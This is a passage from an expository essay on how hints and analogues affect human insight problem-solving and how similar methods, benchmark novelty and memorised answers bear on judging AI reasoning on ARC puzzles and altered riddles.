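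In *When insight just won't come* (2001), Chronicle, Ormerod and MacGregor tested a stronger hint for the nine-dot problem. They gave people a visual cue to the space outside the square of dots and a verbal hint to use it, but the two together improved performance only slightly. In another experiment, people practised producing the shape of the correct solution in closely related puzzles, but almost none of them then solved the ordinary nine-dot problem.

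Ohlsson, who had proposed representational change theory, came to a similar conclusion with Trina Kershaw in 2004. They argued that the nine-dot problem is hard because of a combination of how people perceive the dots, what they already know, and how much they have to keep track of. One difficulty is that two of the three turns in the solution come at points where there is no dot. Kershaw and Ohlsson found that puzzles with more such turns are harder. Training aimed at all three sources of difficulty raised the solution rate, but removing only one source had a limited effect.

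Öllinger and colleagues' ten-penny problem shows in more detail how a hint can change someone's approach without helping them solve the puzzle. The task is to arrange ten pennies in five rows of four. The solution is a five-pointed star, with pennies at its tips and at the inner points where its lines cross, so every penny belongs to two rows. The researchers gave 120 people 15 minutes each. After five minutes, one group got a hint to use lines instead of pennies. Another group also learned that pennies could rest where lines cross, and a third learned that each of the five lines should have exactly four crossings. The control group got no hint.

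| Hint after five minutes | Never moved beyond single pennies afterwards | Solved the problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 10% |
| Use lines | 3% | 7% |
| Use lines and their crossings | 7% | 21% |
| Draw five lines with four crossings each | 0% | 72% |

Almost everyone who received the hint about lines dropped the assumption it targeted and stopped drawing only single pennies. But they solved the problem no more often than people who got no hint, and even the rise to 21% was not statistically significant. Öllinger and colleagues conclude that dropping the false assumptions is necessary but not sufficient, since solvers also need a way to tell whether an arrangement is getting closer to the goal.

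The strongest hint amounts to a rule to draw five lines that all cross one another at different points. Such lines have 5 × 4 ÷ 2 = 10 crossings, with four on each line, so anyone who follows the rule has solved the problem. Yet 28% of the people given this hint failed, although the researchers had expected nearly all of them to succeed.

When a hint to drop an assumption doesn't help people solve a puzzle, they may still have held the assumption, since it may have been only one of several obstacles. Similarly, an AI model that still fails an ARC task after someone points out how to divide up the grid may have had trouble with that step as well as others.

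### Knowing a useful story without using it

The best-known analogue hints come from experiments with Duncker's radiation problem. A patient has a stomach tumour that doctors cannot operate on. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so they meet at the tumour.

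Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, wrote a story with the same structure. A general wants to capture a fortress with many roads leading to it. All the roads are mined in such a way that small groups can pass but a whole army would set off the mines. The general sends small groups down different roads at the same time, and they meet at the fortress.

In one experiment, people read a story and then tried the radiation problem, knowing that the story might contain a hint. Of those who read about the attack, 76% proposed sending rays from several directions, compared with 8% of those who read no story. A third group read a version in which the general divides the army in the same way, but for a parade to impress a dictator, and 49% of them solved the problem. The lower rate suggests that people relied partly on the similarity between the attack and the radiation problem,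 and not only on the idea of dividing a force.

Gick and Holyoak then tested whether people would use the story without being told it was relevant. They had 27 people memorise three stories, including the one about the fortress, as if for a memory test. Afterwards, 12 of them tried the radiation problem with a hint that one of the stories might help, and 11 (92%) solved it. Of the other 15, who got no hint, 3 (20%) solved it, and Gick and Holyoak think that perhaps only one of the three had used the story. Both groups remembered the story equally well, recalling about 32 or 33 of its 43 statements. The people without the hint had the useful knowledge, but most said it had not occurred to them to use it.

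The groups were small, and the effect was weaker when Gick and Holyoak left out the two irrelevant stories. Without those stories, 43% of people solved the problem before the hint and 76% had solved it by the end. Many people who could use the story still did not do so until someone told them to.

In *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) looked for ways to make people think of the story unprompted. Participants read two stories with the same kind of solution, and some also wrote down what the stories had in common. Everyone tried the radiation problem first without a hint and then with one. The last column below includes people who solved it before the hint.

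| Compared the stories? | Delay before the radiation problem | Solved before the hint | Solved in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | 47% | 68% |
| No | None | 16% | 74% |
| Yes | 30 minutes | 11% | 71% |
| No | 30 minutes | 10% | 58% |
| Yes | One week | 7% | 47% |
| No | One week | 6% | 38% |

With no delay, comparing the stories nearly tripled the solution rate before the hint but made little difference to the total rate. So the comparison seems to have helped people notice that the stories were relevant rather than apply them once they knew. Half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire removed the advantage. The rates before the hint fell to about 10%, the same rate earlier studies had found among people who read no relevant story, but most people could still use the stories when asked to. In later experiments, Catrambone and Holyoak got people to use the stories unprompted after a week.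 This took three stories, detailed questions about them, and a radiation problem reworded to emphasise what it had in common with the stories.

People may do better when they see the problem before the useful information. Christensen and Schunn (2005) gave people cues related to insight problems they had tried and failed to solve, without saying that the cues were relevant, and found that people used them. Gick and Holyoak, however, found no benefit from this order. Of the people who had already worked on the radiation problem, 35% solved it straight after the story, compared with 41% of those who had not. Failure to retrieve an analogue is therefore common but not universal, and it depends on details of the procedure that are unrelated to how well people reason.

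Retrieval is also only one step in solving a problem by analogy. Novick and Holyoak (1991) separate it from mapping the parts of the old problem onto the new one and from adapting the old solution. For example, the fortress story does not fit the radiation problem perfectly, because the mines would destroy the army, whereas the rays damage the tissue. Someone who solves the problem with the story's help has reused knowledge but has also worked out relations between two situations that look very different. This ranks above matching a known schema on the four-grade scale, since most participants had no general schema for such problems before they made the comparison.

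Experimenters can't be sure which analogues people already know. One participant in the 1980 study credited the solution to an advertisement about repairing light bulbs, in which lasers from several angles pass harmlessly through the glass and fuse the broken filament where they meet. That participant had also read the fortress story, so nobody can tell which came to mind first. The uncertainty is far greater with a language model, because its training text may contain the light-bulb example, the fortress story, and the radiation problem with its answer.

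Analogues can also narrow people's thinking. Only 2% of people who had read the attack story suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 28% of those who had read no story. In another experiment, people first had to suggest how the general might take the fortress. Many suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road. Of these, 42% went on to propose spreading the ray treatment out over time, compared with 14% of the others. Spreading the treatment out doesn't work, because the rays affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally.

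### Separating finding a rule from applying it

Rule hints let an experimenter estimate how often a solver finds a puzzle's rule unaided. Suppose a solver succeeds by first finding the rule, with probability *u*, and then applying it correctly, with probability *a*. The unaided success rate is then *u* × *a*. If the experimenter states the rule, the solver only has to apply it, so the success rate is *a*. Dividing the unaided rate by the rate with the hint gives *u*.

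Two AI systems that each solve 20% of a set of puzzles could differ like this:

| | Unaided | With the rule given (*a*) | Finds the rule (*u*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 20% | 25% | 0.80 |
| System B | 20% | 80% | 0.25 |

Suppose System A finds the rule in 80 out of 100 puzzles but applies it correctly in only 20 of those. System B finds the rule in 25 and also applies it correctly in 20. System A is much better at fluid reasoning, but both systems get the same ordinary score. This pattern is realistic, since models sometimes state the right rule and then draw the wrong grid.

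If the strongest ten-penny hint is treated as a statement of the rule, *u* for people is about 0.14 (10% divided by 72%). The same division works for analogue hints if *u* stands for noticing that the analogue is relevant. Among Catrambone and Holyoak's participants who had no delay, *u* was 0.69 for those who compared the stories and 0.22 for those who did not. These figures are a little too high, because a few people would have solved the problem without any story.

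The calculation assumes that every unaided success comes from finding the rule, which is false if the system remembers some of the answers. If System B had recalled 10 of its 20 correct answers from training, it would have solved 10 of the other 90 puzzles unaided and 70 of them with the rule, so its real *u* on those puzzles would be 0.14 instead of 0.25. If it had recalled all 20, it would have found no rules, and the formula would still give 0.25. An unintended rule that happens to produce the right grid has a similar effect.

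The formula also assumes that, across puzzles, the difficulty of finding a rule is unrelated to the difficulty of applying it. Suppose half of 100 puzzles are easy and half are hard. On the easy ones, a system finds half the rules and can apply 80% of those it is given. On the hard ones, it finds none and can apply 20%. It solves 20 puzzles unaided and 50 with the rules, which makes *u* 0.4, although it finds only 25 of the 100 rules. Easy rules are probably often easy to apply as well, so the formula will tend to overestimate how often a system finds the rule. Calculating *u* separately for puzzles of similar difficulty would reduce the error.

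The wording of the rule also affects *u*. System A might have scored 25% because it misunderstood the sentences describing the rules. If it could apply half of the rules it understands, its *u* would be 0.4, not 0.8. A statement can also make *u* too low by doing some of the applying for the solver. Even a good statement may work better alongside examples. In 1983, Gick and Holyoak found that people were more likely to solve the radiation problem if the two stories they read came with a sentence stating the general principle. Boyce and colleagues replicated this result in 2023, according to FORRT's *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, an entry in a catalogue of replication studies.

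Ivan Ash and colleagues, as summarised by Ammalainen and Moroshkina, raise a more basic objection. Hints can help for several reasons, so a rise in the solution rate does not show that the solver restructured the problem. Ash and colleagues think researchers should study restructuring when it happens spontaneously. The nine-dot problem supports their objection. Someone who learns the first line has fewer lines left to find, and would do better even if their view of the problem had not changed. Supporters of Ohlsson's theory and of the search view would both expect this improvement.

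The objection most weakens claims based on assumption hints, which researchers have used to argue that solvers were missing a particular change of view. It weakens the calculation less, because *u* is only the chance of finding the rule, however the solver finds it. For the same reason, *u* can't separate fluid reasoning from schema matching. A programmer who recognises the Kronecker product in the yellow grid would have a high *u* on puzzles of that sort, and so would a person who worked the rule out from scratch.

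Misleading hints offer a partial check, because if a hint makes people do worse, its effect can't come from shortening the search. Ammalainen and Moroshkina gave people anagrams such as LACDEN, whose solution is CANDLE but which also contains the letters of DANCE. Before solving, people saw a picture of one of the two words, shown so that they could not report what it was. The picture of the wrong word made correct solutions less likely, while the picture of the right word made them no more likely but did make them feel sudden more often. The first idea that comes to mind can evidently get in the way, and a hint can change how a solution feels without changing how often people reach it.

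### Hints for language models

Han, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, gave AI models hints as part of a larger study of how they solve brainteasers. They took the 250 mathematical and 250 logical puzzles that users of the website Braingle had rated hardest and removed the ambiguous ones, leaving 242 and 236. Each puzzle had a hint, either from the website or from university students in a mathematics club. OpenAI's o3 model judged whether answers were correct. The researchers checked 20 of its judgements for each model and agreed with all of them.

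The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved by the four strongest of the seven models, which were asked to reason step by step.

| Model | Maths, no hint | Maths, hint | Logic, no hint | Logic, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 79.6 | 82.8 | 68.4 | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8 | 72.4 | 44.6 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0 | 69.2 | 49.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 37.8 | 41.6 |

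Hints raised the score in 12 of 14 comparisons across seven models and two sets of puzzles, but never by more than 5.6 percentage points. With hints, o3 solved about eight more of the mathematical puzzles. On the 50 hardest mathematical puzzles, two models improved with hints, three got worse and two stayed the same. Han and colleagues conclude that the models lack some of the necessary insights and benefit when hints supply them. The direction of the results supports this, but the effect is small compared with the jump from 20% to 92% in the radiation experiment.

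There are at least three possible reasons for that. The hints may have been weak, as hints on puzzle websites often are, and Han and colleagues did not sort them by what they gave away. The puzzles may also have had several obstacles, like the nine dots. By o3's count, the published solution to a logic puzzle has 8.6 steps on average, of which 2.4 are creative and the rest routine, so a single hint would often leave much of the work undone. And the models may have already seen some of the answers in training, since the puzzles and answers are on a public website, in which case a hint would add nothing. Han and colleagues argue that contamination can't be too serious because the models still fail many of the puzzles, but those failures are little evidence that the models hadn't seen the answers to the ones they solve.

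The results also show why ordinary hints can't replace rule hints in the calculation. Dividing o3's two scores on the mathematical puzzles gives a *u* of 0.96, which would mean it almost always finds the key idea by itself. The same division for DeepSeek-V3 gives 1.04, which is impossible because *u* is a probability.

The study's other main measure is the method a model uses. Han and colleagues call a solution brute force if it works through possibilities until one fits, and creative if it reframes the problem or uses a shortcut that avoids most of the work. In one puzzle about a six-digit number, for example, a long clue describes the sum of the number and five rearrangements of it, and says that the first and last digits of this sum match the number's last two digits in some order. The rearrangements are the number's other five rotations, so each digit appears once in every column and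 the sum must be 111,111 times the total of the digits. The published solution begins with this observation, which quickly leaves only a few candidates. o3 left the clue until last and used it to check the candidates that remained. For 416723, it wrote out all six numbers and added them up to get 2,555,553. It never used the shortcut of multiplying the total of the digits, 23, by 111,111, which gives the same sum.

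All the models solved a sizeable share of the puzzles without brute force, but all sometimes used it where the published human solution did not. The more capable models generally used it less. Models used brute force more often on puzzles whose published solutions they could not summarise accurately, which suggests that they tend to resort to it when they cannot grasp the better idea. Hints made brute force less common, especially when combined with an instruction to reason rigorously and avoid guessing. As with the ten-penny problem, a hint could change the solver's method more clearly than it changed the result.

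These comparisons depend on o3's classification of written solutions, including its own. A model can try hundreds of possibilities in hidden reasoning and then write up a tidy argument, so models may use more brute force than the classification shows. Even so, the classification provides information that a score does not, and any reader can see the contrast between the two solutions to the six-digit puzzle.

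Han and colleagues used only a small part of the method psychologists have developed with people. They did not compare hints of increasing strength, as Öllinger and colleagues did, include misleading hints, or test whether a model would use a helpful story from earlier in the conversation unprompted. Their closest equivalent to a rule hint was a list of the main steps in a solution. They report that models given this list could solve some of the hardest puzzles they had failed without it, but the main text gives no success rate from which to calculate *u*. The models tested are also well behind today's best.

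ARC tasks would suit a rule-hint experiment better than brainteasers do, because their rules usually fit in a sentence or two and a program can check the answer cell by cell. An experimenter could give a model the same tasks with the rule, without it, and with a true but useless sentence of the same length, to check whether extra text alone makes a difference. The tasks would have to be ones the model often fails. If a model already solves 96% of a set unaided, the formula requires both *u* and *a* to be at least 0.96, so stating the rules would add almost nothing. It would still be unknown whether such a model worked the rules out or recognised them, which depends on whether the puzzles were new to it.

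## What makes a puzzle new to an AI model

How new a puzzle is depends on the solver, because even an unpublished puzzle may be familiar to a model that has trained on a million similar ones.

### Four levels of novelty

The task with the yellow cells, in which copies of a 3×3 grid replace that grid's coloured cells, can be new or familiar to a model at four levels. The first is the item, which is the particular test grid with its answer. The second is the template, which is the rule that stays the same when the grid changes. The third is the distribution, which is all the puzzles the designers might have produced, with their usual grid sizes, colours and kinds of rule. The fourth is the concepts the rule uses, here copying and position.

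New items are easy to make. A 3×3 grid that uses black and one other colour can have 511 patterns in each of nine colours, so there are 4,599 possible test grids, each with a different answer. If a model has practised on 1,000 of them, each of the other 3,599 is a new item, but the template, distribution and concepts are familiar, so the model only has to match a known schema.

Developers can produce such items in any quantity. *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (Ingram and Merritt, 2025) uses re-arc, a set of programs by Michael Hodel that generates endless examples of the 400 training tasks in ARC-AGI-1. But a familiar template doesn't guarantee success. Ingram and Merritt describe a study by Li and colleagues, who trained a separate network on each of the 400 tasks, with up to a million examples per task. On one task about packing shapes, the network never got the answer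 right.

It takes more to make the yellow-cell task new at the other levels:

| Level | A change that would make the puzzle new at this level |
|---|---|
| Item | A different pattern of coloured cells |
| Template | Copies replace the cells of the commonest colour, whichever it is |
| Distribution | The copying happens in a game, and the player has to act to discover it |
| Concepts | The rule depends on a notion the solver does not have |

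ARC's designers restrict its tasks to core knowledge, so the tasks are not meant to involve new concepts. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a blog post about training a small model from scratch, Vakde goes further and says that every concept in the evaluation tasks also appears in the public training tasks.

Familiarity with the distribution of puzzles is the easiest kind to overlook. It suggests which rules to try first, though it doesn't give the solver the rule. A person attempting their first ARC puzzle lacks this familiarity. Nguyen and Trinh (2026) measured some of the regularities in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*. In the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, the output grid has the same shape as the input in about 70% of example pairs. In three quarters of the training tasks, all the input grids within a task have the same most frequent colour.

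*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested the difference between a new item and a new template. It gave AI systems 200 puzzles generated from 25 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, so each task appeared several times with different grids. The systems received a penalty for every wrong answer and every example they asked to see. They were then tested on 100 new grids from the same 25 tasks and on 100 tasks they had not seen in the experiment. Systems that stored a program for each task they solved had penalties 65% and 81% lower than the same models without a memory on the familiar tasks, but only 3% and 5% lower on the unfamiliar ones, which is indistinguishable from zero.

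In another condition, the researchers trained the smaller model to imitate the larger one's moves. This saved 57% on familiar tasks and 29% on unfamiliar ones, so training can improve performance on rules it didn't include. The model may have become better at working out rules, but it may also have picked up the habits of ARC's designers or become better at judging when an example is worth requesting.

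### Why a private test set seemed to rule out memorisation

The case for ARC as a test of fluid reasoning rested on its private tasks. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Developers never see the private tasks, so no model has trained on the answers.
2. Each task has its own rule, unlike that of any other task or anything on the web, so no model has trained on the rule.
3. A few example pairs are not enough to learn a rule by statistical fitting.
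4. A model that solves a private task must therefore have worked out its rule on the spot.

Premise 1 concerns contamination, the presence of test items or their close relatives in a model's training data. The premise is safest for the fully private tasks, which systems attempt on computers without internet access. ARC Prize also has a semi-private set for commercial models, and testing them sends the tasks to their developers' servers. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, acknowledge some risk of leakage from this set.

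Comparing scores on public and hidden tasks can help show whether a model relies on stored answers. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports that one solver got 76.1% on the public evaluation tasks and 72.9% on the semi-private ones. If the solver had relied heavily on stored answers to public tasks, the gap should have been larger. Land suggests that disabled tools and server failures may explain part of the gap. But familiarity with the general kind of task would raise both scores, so the comparison can't detect it.

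Training on a task does not always lead to recall, either. Nguyen and Trinh trained a language model to answer without writing out its reasoning, then continued its training on 1,147 official ARC tasks, each in 16 rotated, reflected or recoloured versions. When they tested it on nine grids from five of those tasks, it got all nine wrong.

Premise 2 is mostly sound, although the uniqueness of tasks has to be checked. Six of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks reappear among the 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, each with one more example pair. The larger difficulty is that a rule can be unique as a whole even when all its parts are familiar.

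The weak point is premise 3, which assumes that the model began learning only when it saw the example pairs. Suppose a solver already has 1,000 candidate rules, and each example pair eliminates nine in ten of the wrong ones. After three pairs, about one wrong rule remains beside the right one, and the solver has two attempts, so it can try both. Three pairs are therefore enough to select the rule from a large stock, though they would be far too few to learn it from nothing.

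In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation describes how a developer could prepare a model for ARC puzzles in advance. The developer asks a model to invent ARC-like tasks and solve them, keeps the solutions that pass an automatic check, trains the model on the reasoning that led to them, and repeats the cycle. After millions of tasks, the training data could cover the likely puzzles so densely that the model would need to adapt little or not at all at test time. The Foundation believes that something like this has happened to both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally".

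If that is right, step 4 doesn't follow. A private task can be a new item with a new rule and still require little fluid reasoning, because the model was trained on many similar tasks. The argument still supports the narrower conclusion that a model solving a truly private task has not recalled its answer.

### The colour code

The Foundation's evidence for this belief comes from its own tests of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt presented the grids as digits, with no mention of ARC or of the digits standing for colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless included references to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching ARC's colour key.

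This is unlikely to be luck. A model that assigned ARC's ten colours to the ten digits at random would get the colours of two particular digits right one time in 90, and it would first have to connect the digits with colours. The model had evidently learned about ARC in training and recognised the format from rows of digits alone.

The colour code shows that the model was familiar with ARC's format, which makes it more likely that it was also familiar with the distribution of puzzles. But the published evidence is a short excerpt from one model's reasoning, and it doesn't show that the model recalled any answers. The code appears in research papers and in software for displaying ARC grids, so a model could learn it without seeing a solution to the task it is given. The excerpt also doesn't show that Google trained the model on generated puzzles. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot determine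 whether the overfitting was accidental or quantify how much it helps. Measuring the effect on the score would take an experiment that changes how the puzzles look but keeps their rules the same.

### Where the knowledge behind the scores came from

ARC scores have risen in several jumps, each with a different method. The table lists the main jumps. The 2024 winners were a team called the ARChitects, and NVARC is a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA.

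| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1, private | Program search | about 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1, private | The ARChitects, test-time training | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | OpenAI's o3 | 75.7% to 87.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, private | NVARC, synthetic data and test-time training | 24.03% |
| By February 2026 | ARC-AGI-2, leaderboard | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
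| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2, private | Yi-Chia Chen's system | 91.25% |

In the program search of 2020, the knowledge came from the author's library of grid operations. Case and Danger recently built a solver in the same tradition, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It has no neural network, and pattern-matchers for core knowledge guide its search. It solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, using 30 seconds of processor time on each. Such a program has no training data to contaminate, but its pattern-matchers can still encode its authors' knowledge of what ARC puzzles are like.

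With test-time training, a model gets part of its knowledge from the puzzle itself. NVARC's system, as Nguyen and Trinh describe it, makes 128 altered copies of the example pairs by rotating, reflecting and recolouring them, and trains a temporary set of extra weights on the copies. It then generates candidate answers for several rotated and recoloured views of the test grid and favours those that are consistent across the views. The procedure's designers also supplied the knowledge that an ARC rule normally still applies when the whole puzzle is rotated or its colours are swapped.

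The rest of NVARC's knowledge came from practice. Before it saw any hidden task, the model had trained on 3.26 million samples from 104,539 puzzles, about 90% of them synthetic. But this small model, at least, still had to adapt to each puzzle. When Nguyen and Trinh ran the released model on hidden tasks without test-time training or its usual search, it scored 10.42%, against an average of 28.96% for the full system. The 10.42% comes from a single run, but the difference is large.

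They also found that the benefit of more practice depended on the kind of puzzle. Further training on the public ARC tasks raised the average hidden score to 31.72%. Training that included synthetic tasks did no better, even with 95,993 tasks built from 12,000 rules. In one case, practice on 36,000 synthetic tasks raised the model's accuracy on new puzzles from the same generator from 5.8% to 61.7%, but the number it solved in a sample of 47 real ARC puzzles went from 9 to 8.

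These synthetic puzzles differed from real ones in obvious ways. In the 12,000-rule collection, for example, every input had six colours, and the output rarely had the same shape as the input. The result therefore qualifies the Foundation's account. Generating millions of tasks helps a developer little unless those tasks resemble the ones in the test. The result doesn't refute the account, because NVARC had already trained its model on tens of thousands of synthetic puzzles, and most of the versions with added synthetic data had only one hidden run each.

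OpenAI's o3 was trained on a much wider range of text and in step-by-step reasoning. ARC Prize reported at the time that OpenAI had also trained the tested version on 75% of the public training tasks, so it had already been exposed to the format. The higher of its two scores took about 170 times as much computation as the lower one, and Vahdati and colleagues put o3's cost at $4,500 per task. That much computation suggests that o3 was not simply looking up answers, but it could still have been searching at length through familiar kinds of rule.

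The highest recent scores come from systems in which language models write programs and test them on the examples. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), independent agents do this in separate workspaces, and another component inspects and revises their answers. The system runs offline on an openly available model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. Nguyen and Trinh used the same model with the same hardware and time limits, and also included a tool for checking programs, but scored 56.67%. What the original model had learned can't explain this 30-point gap, which must come from how Frieder ran and further trained the model.

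Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks in the 2026 competition. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports the winning score and says that it came from the hidden part of the test. These systems could not have stored the answers, but they could plausibly have succeeded through familiarity with the distribution of tasks, because tasks in the same format have been public for seven years.

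CompressARC, a tiny network that Chollet and colleagues describe, is at the opposite extreme. It starts from random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, so it has no practice on other puzzles, only the structure its designers gave it. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2. A solver can evidently find some ARC rules from the examples alone, though this one finds few of the harder ones.

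### Practice on human tests

Tests of fluid intelligence in people have the same weakness. Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell analysed the advanced version of Raven's Progressive Matrices in 1990 and found that five types of rule account for most of the items. In one type, the same three shapes appear in every row in a different order. The researchers then wrote two programs with rule types built in. One did about as well as the typical student in their sample, and the other about as well as the best. The better program had one more type of rule and was better at keeping track of several goals at once.

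Neither program had to discover that such rules exist. Similarly, a person who has learned the five types only has to identify the ones that apply and combine them without losing track. That is still demanding, but it is a different task from solving a matrix problem for the first time.

ARC is more varied. Ingram and Merritt sorted the 400 training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 into nine categories, but these are broad, such as tasks about which regions connect. A solver that knows a task's category still has to work out most of the rule.

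People also tend to score higher on Raven's test the second time they take it. Taylor Hayes, Alexander Petrov and Per Sederberg (2015) recorded the eye movements of 35 people who took it twice and attributed about a third of the variation in their gains to changes in strategy. Few psychologists would conclude from such a gain that a person had become more intelligent. Psychologists treat the first score as more informative because they assume that test-takers have had little practice.

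That assumption is usually reasonable for people taking ARC. The volunteers who tried ARC-AGI-2 had no special training, and Vahdati and colleagues give their average score as 60%. A language model is more like someone who has practiced for years, and nobody outside the company that trained it knows what material it practiced on.

### Making puzzles new again

The Foundation's main remedy is to draw the private tasks from a different distribution than the public ones. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. ARC-AGI-3, the collection of games, has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, and the hidden games rely on mechanics that rarely appear in the public ones. Training on imitations of the public games should therefore help less.

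The hidden games are also harder, so a model that does worse on them may be struggling with novelty, difficulty or both. A hidden game can also be unlike every game the Foundation has published and still resemble something in a model's training data. The designers try to avoid similarities to existing video games, but they can't inspect everything a model has learned from.

They also check whether their games differ enough from one another. They take two programs that each solve a different game and test whether a single program, at most half their combined length, could solve both. If so, the games are probably too similar.

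The threshold is lenient. Suppose the programs for two games are each 100 lines long and share 80 lines. A combined program needs the 80 shared lines plus 20 more for each game, or 120 in all. That is only 40% shorter than the two separate programs, which total 200 lines, so the games pass. They would fail only if the combined program had 100 lines or fewer, making it no longer than the program for either game alone. The test catches near-duplicates, but two games can pass with most of their solution in common, and a model that had mastered one would have a considerable head start on the other.

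Nguyen and Trinh compare rules by what they do instead of by the length of their programs. They ran 89,600 candidate rules on a fixed set of grids and rejected any rule that behaved like one already in the collection, or like a rotated or reflected version of one. No two candidates had the same program structure, yet about 35,000 were rejected for this reason. How a rule is written is evidently a poor guide to whether it is new. But rules that behave differently can still be similar. Many of the rules that passed select an object, change its shape and draw the result, and a model could learn that sequence as a general method.

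All these checks compare puzzles with other puzzles, not with a model's training data. An experimenter can avoid this limitation by starting from a puzzle the model almost certainly knows and changing it so that the familiar answer is wrong.

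## Recalling the familiar answer to an altered puzzle

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. When a language model gives this answer, nobody can tell from the answer alone whether it worked out that "Friday" need not be a day or recalled the riddle, which it may have seen many times in training, usually with the answer nearby.

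If the cowboy leaves on Monday instead, the puzzle has no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday. A solver who works from the facts will say so, but one who matches the question to the famous riddle may still bring up the horse. Changing one word therefore separates reasoning from recall, which explain a correct answer to the original equally well. The change also makes the puzzle easier, so if a model does worse on the new version, harder reasoning can't be the cause.

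The content of wrong answers matters here as much as their number. Miscounting the days is an ordinary mistake, but a model that names the horse has used something it stored. An altered riddle doesn't show whether that was the answer itself or only a schema, such as the idea that questions ending in "How is this possible?" need a clever reinterpretation.

### Thirty riddles and their altered versions

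*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) uses the cowboy example to introduce an experiment with 30 pairs of this kind. Each pair consists of a real riddle from the internet and a version with a few words changed so that a literal reading is enough to answer it. In one pair, two fathers and two sons go fishing and take one fish each. In the original they catch three fish, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. The altered version changes the catch to four fish, so the group is four people.

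The researchers gave nine models all 60 items, ten times each, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. The newest models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, came out in early 2026. 100 adults at Princeton University also each answered six of the items on paper.

| | Real riddles solved | Altered riddles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models (average) | 84.9% | 50.7% |
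| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Every model did worse on the altered riddles. Their mistakes were also the kind schema matching predicts, since 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles relied on a trick or reinterpretation. People's most common mistake was to take a real riddle literally and miss the trick.

To check whether memory was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a real riddle's words and asked it to continue the riddle word for word. All nine models could do this for a popular riddle about an echo, but none could for some rarer riddles. The better a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

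These effects are moderate. If a model had a 50% chance of success, recalling a riddle one standard deviation better would be associated with a chance of about 59% on the original version and 43% on the altered one. The result is convincing because the two chances move in opposite directions. If models that remembered more were just better, or well-known riddles were just easier, both chances should have risen.

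The table compares each model's recall with its scores.

| Model | Riddles continued almost word for word | Real riddles solved | Altered riddles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
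| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Eight of the nine models fit the pattern. The three that reproduced the fewest riddles solved 50% to 57% of the altered ones, and the other five solved 35% to 47%. The exception, Gemini 3.1 Pro, shows that a model can have the familiar answer stored without using it. It reproduced as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but it looked for a trick in only about 3% of the altered ones, compared with 78% for Opus.

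It isn't clear what Gemini 3.1 Pro did differently. Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used extended reasoning, but they mention switching it off only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models at default settings, so Gemini may have done some hidden reasoning. Google may also have trained it on altered riddles, which people had been sharing online for some time. In that case, Gemini may have learned "this riddle has probably been changed" as another schema. Or it may just be better at noticing what is being asked.

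The contrast with the human results is weaker than it appears. The researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, so the remaining participants could not be misled by a remembered answer. People who have learned a method can behave much as the models did, as Luchins found in his water jar experiments. A fairer comparison would teach people the 30 riddles first and test them on the altered versions later.

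Some of the altered riddles are also poor tests. In the version of the cowboy pair that the models saw, the cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday. A model that names the horse Sunday gets full credit as long as it treats Monday as a day, because that story is also consistent. Another riddle mentions a railroad crossing and asks whether you can spell "that" without any R's, and the trick is to spell the word "that". The altered version asks for no T's, and the expected answer is that this is impossible because "that" contains a T. This answer still depends on the trick reading, although the answer key lists it as literal. The fishing pair is a better test because the familiar answer, three people, contradicts the four fish.

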